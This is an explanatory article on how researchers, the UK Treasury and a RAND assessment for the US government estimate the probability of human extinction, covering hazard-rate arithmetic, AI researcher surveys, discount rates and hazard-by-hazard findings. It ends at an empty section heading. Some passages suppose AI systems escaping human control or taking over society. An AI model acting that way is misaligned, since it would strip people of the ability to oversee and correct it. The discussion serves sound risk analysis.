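# How governments, think tanks, banks, insurers and forecasters estimate the probability of human extinction

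## What an extinction probability says

Human extinction means that no human beings are left alive. An extinction probability is a number for how likely that is, usually within a stated period. A finance ministry that weighs costs today against benefits in fifty years has to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to receive them. An insurer needs to know where its models stop working, and a government risk office has to decide which disasters to plan for. Some of these bodies publish an extinction probability, some publish a figure that implies one, and others refuse to give any. Much of the older work concerns asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war. Today the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), and the best-known numbers come from researchers who work on AI or its risks.

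Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from that gap. Part of the spread among specialists is real disagreement, but a good part comes from people answering different questions.

### Outcome, cause and condition

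Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe or global catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, so it would include a world where people live on under AI systems they can never again control. A global catastrophe does severe harm to civilisation worldwide but may leave survivors who recover. Thresholds for a global catastrophe vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a literature review, cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population dying.

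Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole. If the chance of existential catastrophe is 10%, the chance of extinction is at most 10%, but it could be 9% or 0.1%. The two probabilities could be far apart because extinction is hard to cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe would have to reach practically everyone, in all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Baum (2020) notes more generally, in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, that the probability depends on how severe an event the analyst means, and that the analyst has to account for this.

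In casual use, people mostly ignore the distinction. "P(doom)" informally means a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

An extinction estimate also needs to specify which causes it covers. A figure for all causes has to be at least as large as a figure for AI alone, and forecasters can disagree about what counts as AI. If a terrorist uses an AI system to help design a pathogen that kills everyone, one forecaster might attribute the extinction to AI and another to engineered pandemics. Adding the first forecaster's AI figure to the second's pandemic figure may count that scenario twice.

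Some estimates are also conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Quoting the 10% without its condition overstates what the expert believes, by an amount that depends on how likely the expert thinks rapid progress is.

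### Converting between horizons

A 10% chance over ten years and a 10% chance over a century are very different claims. To compare them, analysts use the annual hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already.

Call the rate h and the number of years T. Cut the T years into n short stretches. The chance of getting safely through one stretch is 1 − hT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hT/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the stretches get shorter this approaches exp(−hT). The probability P that the event happens at some point in the period is whatever is left over:

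P = 1 − exp(−hT), which rearranges to h = −ln(1 − P)/T.

A 10% probability of extinction in ten years implies a constant hazard rate of h = −ln(0.9)/10 = 0.1054/10, or about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough here, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as the probabilities grow. At the same rate, the probability over a hundred years is 65%, whereas multiplying 10% by ten would give 100%.

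The formula assumes a constant rate, which is reasonable for asteroids but may well be wrong for AI. A forecaster might think that the danger from AI will peak when the first systems far more capable than people arrive, then drop if humanity survives. In that case, the sum of each year's rate replaces hT, and nobody can work out the yearly pattern from a single total.

### How people arrive at a number

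Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, reviewed 66 sources on the probability of existential hazards. They informally scored each method from very low to high on criteria such as rigour and the handling of uncertainty, and no method scored well on every criterion.

The simplest method is to divide the number of times a type of event has happened by the number of years on record. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one team used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, which works out at less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. Estimates of this kind are the best founded in the field, but they are useless for AI, which has no such record. They are also limited because people can only look back on a history that their species survived, so the record will always show zero human extinctions,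 however high the true rate was.

When an event has never happened, an analyst can borrow a frequency from a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new case is compared. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the species extinctions known to have occurred between 1500 and 2008. That figure is a starting point for humans only if humans are a typical species, and ÓhÉigeartaigh says we have no similar extinctions to draw on. Analysts can also extrapolate from smaller disasters of the same kind. Two researchers did this for biological attacks, assuming that death tolls follow a power law (a pattern in which each doubling of the death toll makes an attack rarer by the same proportion) and using it to estimate the probability of the most extreme attacks. Beard and colleagues rate this sort of extrapolation low for rigour.

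A causal model breaks the route to disaster into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. One estimate treats nuclear war as the end of a chain of four events that starts with a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Fault trees, which come from safety engineering, work backwards from a failure through all the combinations of faults that could produce it. Breaking the problem down has the advantage of making the reasoning visible, but it does not make the answer reliable. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on modified influenza starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

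Structured elicitation is a set procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously and a facilitator sends them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons. Outliers have to justify their answers, and the experts then revise. This can change answers a great deal. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He then pressed them for a fundamental reason it was impossible and had them describe what such a disease would have to be like. Only one expert still held out after that. Beard and colleagues rate the rigour of these techniques medium to high and regret how rarely anyone applies them to extinction.

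The remaining method is personal judgement, in which someone thinks about the matter and names a number. In the review, 45% of sources relied at least partly on opinion with no direct link to a model, data or analytical argument, including every source on AI. The AI literature has grown much larger since 2020, but its best-known figures are still of this type. Beard and colleagues rate individual opinion "very low" for handling uncertainty. They note that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their own uncertainty reliably, but few of those who publish such numbers mention having had any. Polling many people helps if their errors are independent, but researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences probably share some errors.

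### The AI Impacts survey

The most quoted poll comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In autumn 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers.

The headline is a median of 5% for extinction, but the questions did not ask about extinction alone. Each respondent saw one of three versions, and all three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That is much nearer to existential catastrophe. The versions differed in cause and horizon:

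| Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In this table, the median probability of disaster from losing control of AI is twice the median for disaster from AI advances in general. It ought to be lower, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in disaster. The same thing happened in 2022 with different respondents, so chance is a poor explanation. More likely, the wording made respondents picture a vivid scenario. The 100-year limit made no difference to the median. Perhaps respondents think all of the danger falls within a century, or perhaps they write "5%" to mean "small, but I take it seriously".

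In another question, all respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction given as the example, was again 5%, and the mean was 9%.

Critics object mostly to the survey's framing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them take the viewpoint of people who already expect doom, a complaint set out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics also declined, the results would be skewed towards worried respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly convincing reply. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started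 the survey finished it, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

It is harder to tell whether the number means much. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they first saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair point, but it rules out only one possible source of error. AI Impacts also concedes that it cannot tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and it sees some evidence that the share is low.

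### Newer surveys of researchers

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as forthcoming. Two other surveys are more recent, but neither produced a probability.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Its central, open-ended question was what worried them most about AI. Few respondents named an existential threat, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with a 5% median, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at one in twenty and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The team explicitly claims no predictive value for the answers. AI Impacts, which is hardly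 a neutral judge, puts the response rate at 4% and considers the sample weaker than that of its own survey.

More than half of the AI researchers in the latest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In the 2023 survey, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions were different, so support for slowing down may have risen less than the difference between these figures. A researcher could also favour slowing down while giving almost any probability of extinction above zero.

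### Toby Ord's one in six

The standard estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century is one in six. It comes from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the risk from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten, three-fifths of the total, and the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the AI figure as a likelihood of extinction, having warned early in the review that it may use "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" interchangeably. Because the AI figure is part of a total for existential catastrophe, it should carry the same label.

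Ord estimated the risk from each hazard by judging the evidence on it. There is a good deal of evidence on asteroids, but the one in ten for AI is an informed opinion, and Ord says the numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. Critics have called the pandemic and climate figures too high. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophe produced an estimate of 19% for extinction before 2100, which is close to Ord's total, but this is weak support because the survey also collected personal judgements.

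### The staff statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", a phrase quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. In another post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but did not give a probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and gave one: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

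Hubinger's statement is unusually complete because it specifies the outcome (the death of all humans), the cause (AI) and the horizon (ten years). It implies a probability of at least 1.05% a year. Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI over a century comes to about 0.105% a year, a tenth of that, and covers a broader outcome than the death of all humans. The AI Impacts median of 5% in 100 years comes to about 0.05% a year.

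In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's words exactly but a few lines later restates the claim as more than 10% "by 2030". This shortens the period from ten years to little more than four and raises the implied annual rate to nearly 2.5%.

Others who spoke up that week made different claims. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". The opening summary of The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* attaches no date to that estimate. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.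 He expects this if companies build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without better ways of aligning it with human aims. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as saying that "most people could die" as a result. His claim is therefore conditional and concerns loss of control, and even its worst case falls short of extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". His remark, from a personal essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), includes no probability.

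Some readers suspected marketing, with Anthropic's stock market listing only weeks away. Shendruk makes the more basic objection that the 10% sounds like a measurement but has no data behind it. That is an accurate description of the method. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are making "a wild guess". But a lack of data is not a reason to choose a smaller number, and anyone who proposes to ignore the risk is also guessing.

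Axios explains that people in the labs may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears something like the failure rate of an aircraft. If it is shorthand, converting it to 1.05% a year implies more precision than the speaker intended.

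## The extinction rate in British government discounting

Unlike a researcher, a treasury that compares costs today with benefits in a hundred years can't entirely avoid putting a number on the probability of extinction. If it ignores the risk, it is in effect assuming that survival is certain. Suppose a flood barrier would prevent £100 million of damage in 2126. If there is a one in ten chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, the treasury should count that benefit as £90 million at most.

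The British Treasury makes this allowance through its discount rate, the percentage by which it marks down future costs and benefits for each year of delay. The rate comes from the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising public spending. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) builds it from four quantities:

r = δ + L + μg

| Term | Meaning | Treasury value |
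|---|---|---|
| r | Discount rate per year, after inflation | 3.5% |
| δ | Pure time preference: society's impatience to have benefits sooner | 0.5% |
| L | Catastrophic risk | 1.0% |
| μ | How fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer | 1.0 |
| g | Expected yearly growth in consumption per person | 2.0% |

The formula includes the product μg because future people will probably be richer. When μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the value of an extra pound therefore falls by about 2% a year. Adding the other terms gives 0.5% + 1.0% + 2.0% = 3.5%. At that rate, £100 in thirty years counts as £35.63 today. The Treasury lowers the rate to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% for years 76 to 125, so £100 a century from now counts as about £5 today.

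L is the term for catastrophe. A chance of extinction can be added to the other terms in the discount rate because it reduces the expected value of future benefits exponentially, as they do. With a constant hazard rate h, the probability that humanity survives for t years is exp(−ht). Impatience and growth together multiply a benefit in year t by exp(−(δ + μg)t). The product of the two is exp(−(δ + h + μg)t), so h acts as part of the discount rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, stress that h nevertheless differs in kind from impatience. It reflects the probability that people will exist, and someone who thinks future lives matter as much as present ones should still include it.

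### The Stern Review's 0.1%

The economist Nicholas Stern took that position in a review of the economics of climate change, which the Treasury published in October 2006. Stern's team put the cost of unchecked climate change at 5% to 20% of GDP and the cost of avoiding it at about 1%. Most of the costs of cutting emissions come long before most of the benefits, so the case for acting quickly depended heavily on the discount rate.

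*The Stern Review and the discount rate* (Webb, 2008), a briefing for members of Parliament, reproduces the Stern Review team's explanation of the rate it chose. Like the economists Frank Ramsey and Amartya Sen, the team held that the welfare of future generations should count as much as our own. This rules out impatience as a reason to discount, so apart from people getting richer, the only reason left to give future welfare less weight is that the human race may no longer exist. The team considered this unlikely and assumed an extinction rate of 0.1% a year, which it described as a 90% probability of surviving a century. The more exact figures are 90.5% for survival and 9.5% for extinction.

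Stern's team called the 0.1% its rate of pure time preference, δ, and had no separate L. In the Green Book's terms, the team set δ to zero and L to 0.1%, so critics who complain about its pure time preference of 0.1% are quoting its extinction rate.

The Review offered very little evidence for that number. It mentioned dangers such as a meteorite strike or a devastating nuclear war, but the team's explanation gives no frequency, model or survey of experts to justify turning "low" into 0.1%. One economist who answered Freeman and Groom's survey said the figure seemed "sort of pulled out of thin air". That is about right, since it is a personal judgement, like most of the AI figures.

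Natural hazards can't account for Stern's extinction rate of 0.1% a year. The survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests a natural extinction rate below 1 in 870,000 a year, and Stern's rate is 870 times that limit. Almost all of it would have to come from dangers that people create, and the team gave no breakdown of those.

Later estimates are similar or larger. In *A formula for success* (2020), the consultancy Oxera converted Toby Ord's estimate of about 17% for the coming century into an L of around 0.2% a year. Oxera described Ord's figure as the probability of complete extinction and added that L should also allow for lesser collapses. But Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, so the rate for extinction alone should be lower.

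### The Green Book's 1%

The Treasury's L, at 1%, is ten times Stern's rate. If L were only an annual chance of extinction, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Evan Hubinger's statement about AI implies a similar rate, at least 1.05% a year for the next decade. The Treasury has never held such a view, and the history of the number explains why it is 1%.

L entered the Green Book in 2003, when the Treasury adopted the present formula. A footnote in that edition cites four studies for the 1%, which Freeman and Groom have traced. Only one of them, by David Newbery in 1992, is about extinction, and its 1% reflects what he calls the "perceived risk of the end of mankind in 100 years". The other three use an individual's risk of death. Kula (1987), for example, argued that each member of the community discounts future benefits by the probability of not being alive to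 receive them, and so used the average death rate, 1.18% in 1975. Pearce and Ulph (1995) noted that British deaths divided by population came to about the same figure as Newbery's, but they doubted whether a person's risk of death should determine how a government weighs the future.

The agreement between the two kinds of estimate is a coincidence. If 1% of a population dies each year and births replace them, there will be as many people in a hundred years to use a bridge or breathe clean air as there are now, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Freeman and Groom illustrate the mistake of discounting by death rates with two imaginary societies that have constant populations and identical living standards. Everybody dies at 65 in the first and at 70 in the second, and a newborn replaces each person who dies. The two societies are equally well off at any future date, but a discount rate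 based on death rates would be about 1.54% in the first and 1.43% in the second, if ages are evenly spread. With no other discounting, a benefit of 100 a century away would be worth 21 in the first society and 24 in the second, only because people in the first are replaced sooner.

L also covers much more than extinction. In 2003 the Treasury defined it as the likelihood of an event so devastating that all returns from a project are wiped out, "or at least radically and unpredictably altered". Its examples were major wars, natural disasters and technological advances that make a project obsolete. A new kind of train that made an old railway worthless would count. By 2018 the Treasury had redefined L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, including a small premium for "systemic" risk, because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with the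 economy. The latest wording drops obsolescence but keeps natural disasters and the premium. The Treasury has kept L at 1% under all of these definitions.

Stern's team anticipated the comparison and pointed out that a railway can become redundant or be replaced or redesigned, while its own calculation concerned the whole planet. A 1% chance each year that a particular project loses its value is quite believable and compatible with a tiny chance of extinction.

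Freeman and Groom make a similar mistake about outcomes. They cite the astronomer Martin Rees as a second source for a high extinction rate, and convert "fifty-fifty" odds of humanity surviving the century into a hazard rate of 0.7% a year. The arithmetic is right, but in the passage they quote elsewhere in the same review, Rees gives those odds for our present civilisation getting through the century "without a serious setback". A setback could be far less severe than extinction, so the 0.7% is of little use for estimating L in either sense.

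Mixing these outcomes can move the discount rate in the wrong direction. The possibility that humanity will be extinct in fifty years raises the rate, because there is less reason to save for that date. But if a catastrophe might leave survivors in poverty, the rate should be lower, because each pound saved for them would do more good than usual. Freeman and Groom therefore conclude that a positive allowance for disaster may have the wrong sign unless it refers to extinction.

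### What the Treasury does now

The guidance of February 2026 still sets L, which it describes as "the probability of catastrophic risk", at 1.0%. The Treasury has accepted part of Stern's ethical argument about impatience, but not his extinction rate. For projects that run beyond fifty years, appraisers must repeat the calculation with δ at zero to show how much of the result comes from impatience. They keep L at 1%, so the starting rate falls only to 3.0%.

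In June 2026 Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1% but treating it purely as a premium for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. They would add a separate adjustment of −0.5% for rare economic disasters, account for obsolescence in the estimates of each project's benefits, and drop individual death rates. They would also leave extinction risk out of the discount rate, partly because its plausible value is "deeply uncertain". Under their scheme a standard project would get a rate of 3%, and one whose benefits come mainly in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation, would get 1.5%.

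Freeman and Groom's survey found little agreement about what L means. The median answer for its value was 0.7%, but one academic wanted 2%, and another respondent thought a premium that covered catastrophe should be at least 6%. Officials gave a median of 0.01%. The researchers suspect that some people who typed "0.01" meant 1%. These answers are a poor guide to the probability of extinction, since most respondents were probably thinking about the ordinary risks of public investment.

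Ahead of the budget on 28 October 2026, the Treasury announced that it would cut the discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, the radio station WDEZ reported. That matches the recommendation, but the new rate alone doesn't show what the Treasury now thinks about catastrophe, because the old formula also gives 3% if impatience is zero and L stays at 1%.

### A benefit of 100 in 100 years

If impatience and growth are set to zero, only the extinction rate, h, discounts future benefits. A benefit of 100 that arrives in a century then has a present value of 100 × exp(−100h), which is 100 multiplied by the probability that humanity still exists then.

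| Extinction rate per year | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5 |
| 1% | 63.2% | 36.8 |

Raising the rate from 0.01% to 0.1% reduces the value by less than a tenth, while raising it from 0.1% to 1% reduces it by well over half. An analyst who is unsure whether the rate is 0.01% or 0.1% can therefore accept that uncertainty in most appraisals over a century, but mistaking the Treasury's 1% for an extinction rate would greatly change the result.

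Adding the Treasury's 2% for growth back into the discount rate multiplies every value in the table by about 0.135, so the three results become 13.4, 12.2 and 5.0. Most of the fall from 100 to 12.2 comes from the assumption that people in a century will be far richer than we are.

### Was 0.1% chosen to suit the answer?

Stern's critics suspected the team had picked its inputs to get the result it wanted. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Webb quotes, thought the team had hurt its own case by using values "so chosen that they yield desired answers". He was criticising the ethical parameters generally, especially how little weight the Review gave to inequality between generations.

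Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, gives a simple calculation that can be used to test the charge against the extinction rate alone. An investment costs 1% of GDP now and avoids damage worth 5% of GDP in a hundred years. Because GDP grows in the meantime, the benefit divided by the cost is 5 × exp(100(g − r)). With μ at 1, growth cancels out and leaves only the 0.1%, so the ratio is 4.5 and the investment looks excellent. Weitzman guessed that most economists would consider 2% for impatience, 2% for growth and a μ of 2 reasonable. Those values give a discount rate of 6% and a ratio of about one-tenth, which makes the same investment look terrible.

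Weitzman called Stern's choice of parameters "stacking the deck", but the extinction rate Stern chose slightly weakened his case. With a rate of zero the ratio would be 5, and Weitzman remarks that the team could have simplified matters by rounding down. Even with a rate of 1% a year the ratio would be 1.8, and it doesn't fall below 1 until the rate passes 1.6%. The team got its result by ruling out impatience and setting μ to 1, so a challenge to the result should start with those two choices.

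A better version of the objection concerns time horizons. If μ is 1, losing a fixed share of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount every year, however rich people become. Without discounting, that loss adds up to infinity over an endless future, so the total can't be used to compare policies. A small positive discount rate makes the total finite. At 0.1% a year it is 1,000 times the yearly loss, because the survival probabilities sum to 1/h. Stern's team had rejected impatience as a reason to discount, so extinction was the only reason left for a positive rate.

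A positive extinction rate is more accurate than none, even if it is also convenient, because the chance of extinction is surely above zero. This justifies including a rate, but not the particular value chosen. The total would be 10,000 times the yearly loss at a rate of 0.01%, and 100 times at 1%, so for very long horizons the answer depends directly on that value. The rate's defenders can fairly say that the team did not rig it, but nobody measured it, and the team had hardly any evidence for it.

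### Why one fixed rate may be wrong

At a constant rate of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving another 10,000 years, roughly as long as agriculture has existed, is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Accepting that figure means being practically certain that our descendants will never make themselves safer, whether by settling other worlds, controlling dangerous technologies or some means nobody has thought of.

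The chance of long-term survival is much higher if the extinction rate might eventually fall. Suppose the rate is 0.1% a year for the next hundred years, and then there is a 50% chance that it drops permanently to 0.001%. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then at least 0.905 × 0.5 × 0.906, or 41%. That is about 9,000 times higher than if the rate stayed at 0.1%, although the risk over the coming century is the same. Anyone who cares about the far future would therefore value it very differently under the two assumptions.

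The Treasury's approach can be defended on the grounds that its standard schedule stops at 125 years, and the two assumptions in the example agree for the first 100. This is a good defence for a bridge or a hospital if the risk is spread evenly over the period, but it is weaker if the danger comes early, as it might with AI. If the whole 9.5% chance of extinction over the century fell in the next ten years and the risk then disappeared, a benefit of 100 in twenty years' time would be worth 90.5, compared with 98.0 at a steady 0.1% a year. For a benefit in 100 years' time, the two values would be equal.

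The Treasury already departs somewhat from a constant rate. Its discount rate for health benefits omits growth, leaving only δ and L. The rate starts at 1.5% and falls to 1.286% after thirty years and 1.071% after seventy-five, so at least one of them must be falling. If both fall in proportion, L drops to about 0.71%. The Treasury attributes the decline to uncertainty about the future values of its parameters and does not claim that the world will become safer.

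A fixed rate is also a problem when a policy changes the risk of extinction. Freeman and Groom accept a constant rate as a possible shortcut when the background risk is small and government can't affect it. But if a programme to deflect asteroids or make AI safer cut the extinction rate from 0.1% to 0.09% a year for a century, it would raise the chance of survival from 90.5% to 91.4%. An appraiser who used the same discount rate with and without the programme would miss that gain, which is the reason for the spending. Freeman and Groom recommend modelling such risks directly, by estimating the probability of survival with and without the policy.

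## US and other government risk assessments

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security to work with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) on a report assessing the risk of events that could set back civilisation or end the human species. The department commissioned the assessment from RAND, a research organisation. The assessment gives several likelihoods, but none of its own for human extinction.

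### What Congress asked for

The Act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. This is narrower than Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. The Act's definition of global catastrophic risk covers events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

Congress asked for two sets of estimates. The first was "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years", with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. The second was the likelihood and consequences of each of the most worrying threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The wording clearly applies that condition only to the individual threats, which is odd because a total is no easier to estimate than its parts. The Secretary must also explain any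 factors that limit the assessment.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks from the Act that RAND took on. The list applies the feasibility condition to every hazard and omits the cumulative estimate. Congress had also asked for a forecast of how the risk would change over ten years, "both qualitatively and quantitatively", but RAND's summary of trends gives only a direction for each hazard, such as "increasing" or "constant".

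A cumulative figure might not have been much use to Congress. The mathematician Martin Hellman, whose work the RAND team cites, puts the chance of nuclear war at around 1% a year, within a range of 0.3% to 3%. Over 30 years, that range becomes roughly 9% to 59%. Any total for global catastrophe that used his estimate would mostly reflect one person's judgement about nuclear war, and the well-measured natural hazards would hardly change it. A total would still have shown Congress which assumption mattered most.

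### RAND's findings by hazard

| Hazard | Likelihood | What the figure counts | Worst outcome described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once every 15,000 years | Supereruptions | Hundreds of millions to billions of deaths |
| Asteroid or comet | About once every 10 million years | Impacts by objects about 3 km wide | Possible human extinction |
| Nuclear war | "Negligible" to over 80% this century | Outbreak of a nuclear war | Extinction, but only if states design and use weapons to cause it |
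| Climate change | Under 1% | Warming of more than 4°C | Potentially a global catastrophe |
| Pandemic | No overall figure | – | Mass death and social disruption |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | – | Loss of human control over society |

Every likelihood in this table is for an event that might begin a catastrophe. To estimate the probability of extinction, an analyst has to multiply that likelihood by the chance that the event, if it happens, kills everyone, which may be tiny.

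The difference is large for supervolcanoes. A supereruption is at least a hundred times the size of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, and its sulphur can cool the whole planet for years. A return period (the average time between events) of 15,000 years implies a 0.2% chance in the next 30. Willis and colleagues call 15,000 years a minimum, although one of the studies they list has a 95% confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years, which implies a 30-year chance of 0.06% to 0.6%. People have lived through supereruptions, including Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago and Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. If our species is 300,000 years old, the 15,000-year rate implies about twenty of them in that time. Unless our ancestors were very lucky, the 30-year extinction risk from supervolcanoes must be well below 0.2%.

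One impact by a 3 km asteroid every 10 million years works out at a probability of 3 in a million over 30 years. That long-run average is probably too high for the next 30 years, because astronomers have found most of the asteroids more than 1 km wide that could hit the Earth, and none of them is a threat for at least a century. Comets are harder to spot in time, but they make up less than 1% of the impact risk. The RAND team expects that an object 10 km wide, like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs, would kill all humans unless they had prepared well ahead, but such objects arrive much less often than 3 km ones.

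Willis and colleagues report other people's estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, which range from negligible to more than 80% over the century, but make none of their own. Their physical argument about extinction is much more useful. If 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons hit each city of more than 10 million people, the fires would, on worst-case assumptions, put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The impact that killed the dinosaurs put up between 750 million and 2.5 billion tonnes.

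Evidence on radioactive fallout supports a similar conclusion. One physicist estimated in 1976 that a ground explosion with a megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over 2,500 square kilometres, so covering all the land on Earth would take about 60,000 such explosions. Global stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, but most were far smaller than a megaton, and people in good shelters might survive even if lethal fallout covered all land. Willis and colleagues conclude that existing arsenals are unlikely to cause human extinction, but that larger arsenals built to cause it could.

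They also reproduce a table of other people's probabilities. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, nuclear experts gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, about a fifteenth as high. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 4% and 0.074%, a difference of about fiftyfold. The table wrongly lists Ord's estimate for nuclear war as 0.01%. In *The Precipice* it is about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

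Willis and colleagues see a "low, but not zero, probability" that the warming projected for this century threatens civilisation or human survival. Pielke (2024), *Global Existential Risks*, reports this as a finding that climate change is not an existential risk, which fairly summarises their emphasis but is slightly stronger than the original. On pandemics, Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural outbreaks will become more common, but little evidence for estimating the chance of a laboratory accident or an engineered disease.

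### AI without a figure

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that could make other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or falsely warning a national leader of incoming missiles. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts cannot agree on, or do not trust, any probabilities for the outcomes.

They regard the chance of an AI takeover within a century as unknowable, but add that there is "no compelling evidence" one could happen in the next 30 years. Congress asked about that 30-year period, so many readers will conclude that the chance is very low. They cite two works there, an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are a mirage, but neither is about takeover. An AI system could be dangerous without being conscious, and it could become dangerous gradually.

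Elsewhere, the assessment warns against this kind of inference because low confidence is not the same as low probability. It would have been more consistent to apply that warning to AI and say that the evidence supported neither a low figure nor a high one.

The assessments also cite surveys of AI researchers, including a 2022 poll in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. They use these surveys as a guide to opinion in the field and do not adopt the 5% figure. That caution is reasonable, given the problems with question wording in the later AI Impacts survey.

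The AI chapter is also badly out of date. Its examples of large language models include GPT-4 and PaLM, which are far less capable than today's systems. In 2025, RAND published a separate study of whether AI could kill everyone.

### RAND's case for withholding probabilities

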